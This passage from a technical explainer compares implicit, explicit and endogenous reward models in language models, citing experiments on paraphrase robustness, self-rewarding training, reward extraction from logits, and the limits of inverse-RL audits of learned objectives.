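They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. An implicit reward model based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia generated no valid routes, but it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

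Razin and colleagues favour the explanation that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of a response. In the simplest case, each response is one token and training changes only the model's final layer. That layer holds a vector for each token and multiplies it by the model's internal representation of the prompt to get the token's logit. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". The difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax's normalising constant cancels, so training changes only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The change in the normalising constant shifts the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" by the same amount. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the model can only guess which one people prefer.

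An explicit reward model instead represents the prompt and response together, then multiplies that representation by a single vector, which all responses share. Training on "Yes" and "No" moves this vector in the direction that separates their representations. If the representations reflect meaning, the same direction also separates "Sure" from "Never".

With longer responses, raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of its paraphrase, because different tokens compete for probability in similar contexts. Razin's team tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, labelled as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly, even when the prompts used new statements. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but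 the implicit ones scored 2%, so far below 50% that they must have learned to rank the paraphrases in reverse order.

The team then trained on real preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
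| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The proof assumes that the model's internal representations stay fixed, but these experiments trained all the parameters. The researchers also tested whether the gap came from subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities or from using representations from the middle of a response, but neither explained it.

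The wording explanation does not account for the third row, where the implicit models did better on an unfamiliar subject. Lin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback. On the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark, it scored 71.7% as an implicit reward model and 83.0% as an explicit one. After training on Chatbot Arena, the order reversed, with 73.6% for the implicit model and 62.0% for the explicit one. The evidence that implicit models handle rewording poorly is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they handle new subjects.

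### Two judges in the same model

A language model can also judge responses in words when asked which is better. Self-rewarding language models use this ability to score several of their own answers to each prompt, then train on the resulting preference pairs with DPO, and repeat. After a round of training, the model can provide both an implicit reward and a written verdict for any response.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two internal reward models over three rounds with Mistral 7B. They disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs after the first round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third. If their errors were independent, two judges that were each right 75% of the time would disagree on 37.5% of pairs, and a disagreement rate of 50% would mean that at least one was doing no better than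 chance.

They also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually reproduces its training labels, which came from the previous version's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues therefore think much of this disagreement is between the model's current and earlier verdicts. The new verdicts may be better, in which case the model has trained on bad labels, or judging may not have improved.

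To address this, they add a loss that pulls the two predicted preference probabilities together, and run DPO only on pairs where both judges choose the same response. To reduce known biases, they average the written verdicts over two prompt templates and both orders of the responses, and penalise length. The method improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 14%. The model also became a better judge, which agreement alone would not guarantee, because two judges can share a mistake.

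### Rewards from models trained by imitation

All the implicit rewards described so far came from preference data. Two papers from 2025 argue that ordinary next-token training, in which a model learns to predict human or expert text, also produces a reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from IQ-Learn, which searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. For text without discounting, and without IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards, the objective for one demonstration is

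Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0).

Each bracket is the reward that the Q-function implies for a token. The soft values telescope as they did in the token-level derivation of DPO, and here the subtracted V(s_0) removes the starting value too. What remains is

Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t),

which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises. The model's logits can therefore serve as Q-values.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds only without the penalty, which was the only part of the IQ-Learn objective that went beyond imitation. The same paper bounds the error in the recovered reward, but the bound requires a strongly convex penalty, and its proof sets the penalty's gradient to zero at the true reward. With a squared penalty, the true reward would then be zero whatever the demonstrations, so the bound is little help in judging a reward recovered from a fine-tuned model.

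Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use the same correspondence to read an "endogenous reward" from any language model's logits. With a temperature of α, the reward for a token is

r(s_t,a_t) = α·log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}),

and the total for a response is α·log π(y|x) + V(x). For two answers to the same prompt, V(x) cancels, so the ranking depends only on which answer the model finds more probable. The paper accepts that the true reward is not recoverable and proves a result about comparisons instead. If the training text came from a soft-optimal writer, the predicted preference probability is off by at most α/2 times the response length times the largest error in any token's log-probability. At α = 1, an error of 0.01 makes this bound 1 for a response of 200 tokens, which any prediction would satisfy.

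On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%. Prompting the same model to judge scored at best 64.6%, and the best trained reward model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward, scored 70.1%. The endogenous reward scored higher than Skywork-Reward on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but lower on mathematics, code and safety. Qwen's developers had already trained this model on preferences, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone is enough.

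The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. With a system prompt for academic users, it ranked the preferred answer higher in 76.9% of academic pairs, compared with only 32.0% of the same pairs with a prompt for literature and art. The reward is therefore easy to adapt, but a model has no single endogenous reward independent of its instructions.

### A policy is already optimal for its own reward

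Both papers go on to train the model with the reward they extracted from it. The identity implies that this should achieve nothing unless something else changes. Suppose a new policy π′ maximises the reward α·log π plus the entropy bonus that the derivation assumes. The objective is

E_π′[α·log π] − α·E_π′[log π′] = −α·KL(π′ ‖ π),

which is highest when π′ equals π. The same holds for the implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) with a penalty of strength β for leaving π_ref.

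The theory in *Generalist Reward Models* drops the entropy bonus during reinforcement learning, so the best policy always gives the most probable response. This helps only if that response is good. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. If a model had learned the reference policy's probabilities by imitation, always choosing the most probable response would lower its average reward from 1.1 to 1. Doing the same with the optimal policy, which already favours B, would raise the average from 1.53 to 2.

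The paper's theorem bounds how far each policy can fall short of the expert whose text it learned from. The bound grows with the square of the response length for the original model, but only linearly after reinforcement learning. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the policy trained with reinforcement learning is better in any given case.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a frozen copy of the model supplying the reward and a KL penalty of weight 0.01. If the penalty is measured against the starting model and α is 1, the optimal policy is proportional to π^101. A response that was 1.5 times as probable as another then becomes about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as probable, so in practice the penalty hardly limits the sharpening. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This gain is consistent with sharpening, because the original model sometimes drifted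 into nonsense partway through a solution. Both models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so we cannot tell how much of the gain could be had by sampling from the original model at a lower temperature.

*Generalist Reward Models* says that a second round of training would gain nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward. The first round would also have gained nothing if it had included the entropy bonus.

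*Beyond Imitation* changes the baseline and the regulariser. Its reward for a token is

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. With a penalty of strength 1 for leaving π_half, the fine-tuned model would already be optimal. But training starts from π_SFT with a KL weight of only 0.00001. If λ is the strength of a penalty for leaving π_SFT, the optimum is proportional to

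π_SFT·(π_SFT/π_half)^(1/λ).

The reward therefore pushes the policy further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose one response rose from 10% to 20% in that period, while another fell from 50% to 40%. At λ = 1, their relative weights become 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the rising response overtakes the falling one. A reward of log π_SFT alone would have favoured the falling one.

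*Beyond Imitation* fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on the same prompts with this reward. GPT-4o preferred the results to the fine-tuned models' responses 55% to 67% of the time on three sets of instructions. Without subtracting the halfway copy's log-probabilities, the figures were 40% to 51%, so training on the model's own log-probabilities alone gave no real improvement and usually did harm. The paper attributes this to a bias towards short responses. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so stopping early usually gives a higher total. Subtracting another model's log-probabilities removes most of this bias. A copy from about halfway through fine-tuning worked best, because earlier copies were too weak and later ones were too similar to the final model.

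The two papers thus disagree about whether log-probabilities alone can improve a model, perhaps because they study different tasks. In mathematics, a model's most probable solution is often its best, but in open-ended writing the most probable text can be short and dull.

### Whether logits make the reward unique

By the ambiguity theorem, even an exactly known policy determines the reward only up to a free value for each state, called the potential. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that language models are an exception, because the softmax has to normalise the probabilities at every token and this fixes the potential. It concludes that the reward read from the logits is the unique "minimal-norm" reward that explains the data.

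Adding the same number to every logit at one position shapes the recovered reward without changing the policy, so normalisation doesn't fix the potential. For example, logits of 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and 0, but the soft value is 6.31 instead of 1.31. *Beyond Imitation* uses this freedom to prove that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. The next-token loss depends only on probabilities, so it cannot determine the added number either. A trained network's logits have definite values, but their level comes from details such as the starting weights and weight decay.

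Requiring the minimal norm could make the reward unique, since it selects the smallest reward that explains a policy, measured for instance by the sum of squares. But this normalisation is the analyst's choice, like assigning zero reward to a reference action. The paper does not derive it from the softmax or show that the reward in the logits satisfies it. Shifting the logits at one position changes the size of the recovered reward without changing the policy, so the reward in the logits does not have minimal norm in general.

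The method itself does not need uniqueness, because the soft values cancel out of its final training reward:

α·log π_base(a|s) + β·[D(s) − γ·D(s′)].

Here D(s) is the KL divergence between the current policy and a consensus of successful solutions, and β is the weight on that term. The method builds the consensus by sampling 64 solutions per problem and keeping those whose final answer passes a check. The check gives training information that was not in the logits. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.2% to 65.2%, compared with 53.9% for the endogenous reward. This result supports adding a check on answers, but it is not evidence that the logits contain a unique reward.

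### Inferring a model's objectives for an audit

An auditor might hope to use inverse reinforcement learning to find out what a model has learned to pursue in training. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in 2024 on language models trained to produce less toxic text. The best rewards they recovered predicted human preferences about 80% of the time, but different rewards could explain the same behaviour. They could check their results against the known training objective, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective could not do.

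An auditor with access to both the trained model and the model it started from can compute an exact score for any response, up to a constant for each prompt. The score is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give the response. These scores are hard to interpret because every policy is optimal for some reward, including a policy that resulted from a training failure. Finding a reward that fits the model perfectly therefore doesn't show that the model has an objective in any stronger sense.

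The agreement experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how an audit could go wrong. An auditor who scored only the original responses would find that every agreeing answer outscored every disagreeing one, and would conclude that training had rewarded agreement. Paraphrasing the responses would reverse nearly all the rankings. An audit should therefore vary the wording of responses but not their meaning. It should also vary the system prompt, since changing it reversed many of the endogenous reward's rankings on the academic pairs.
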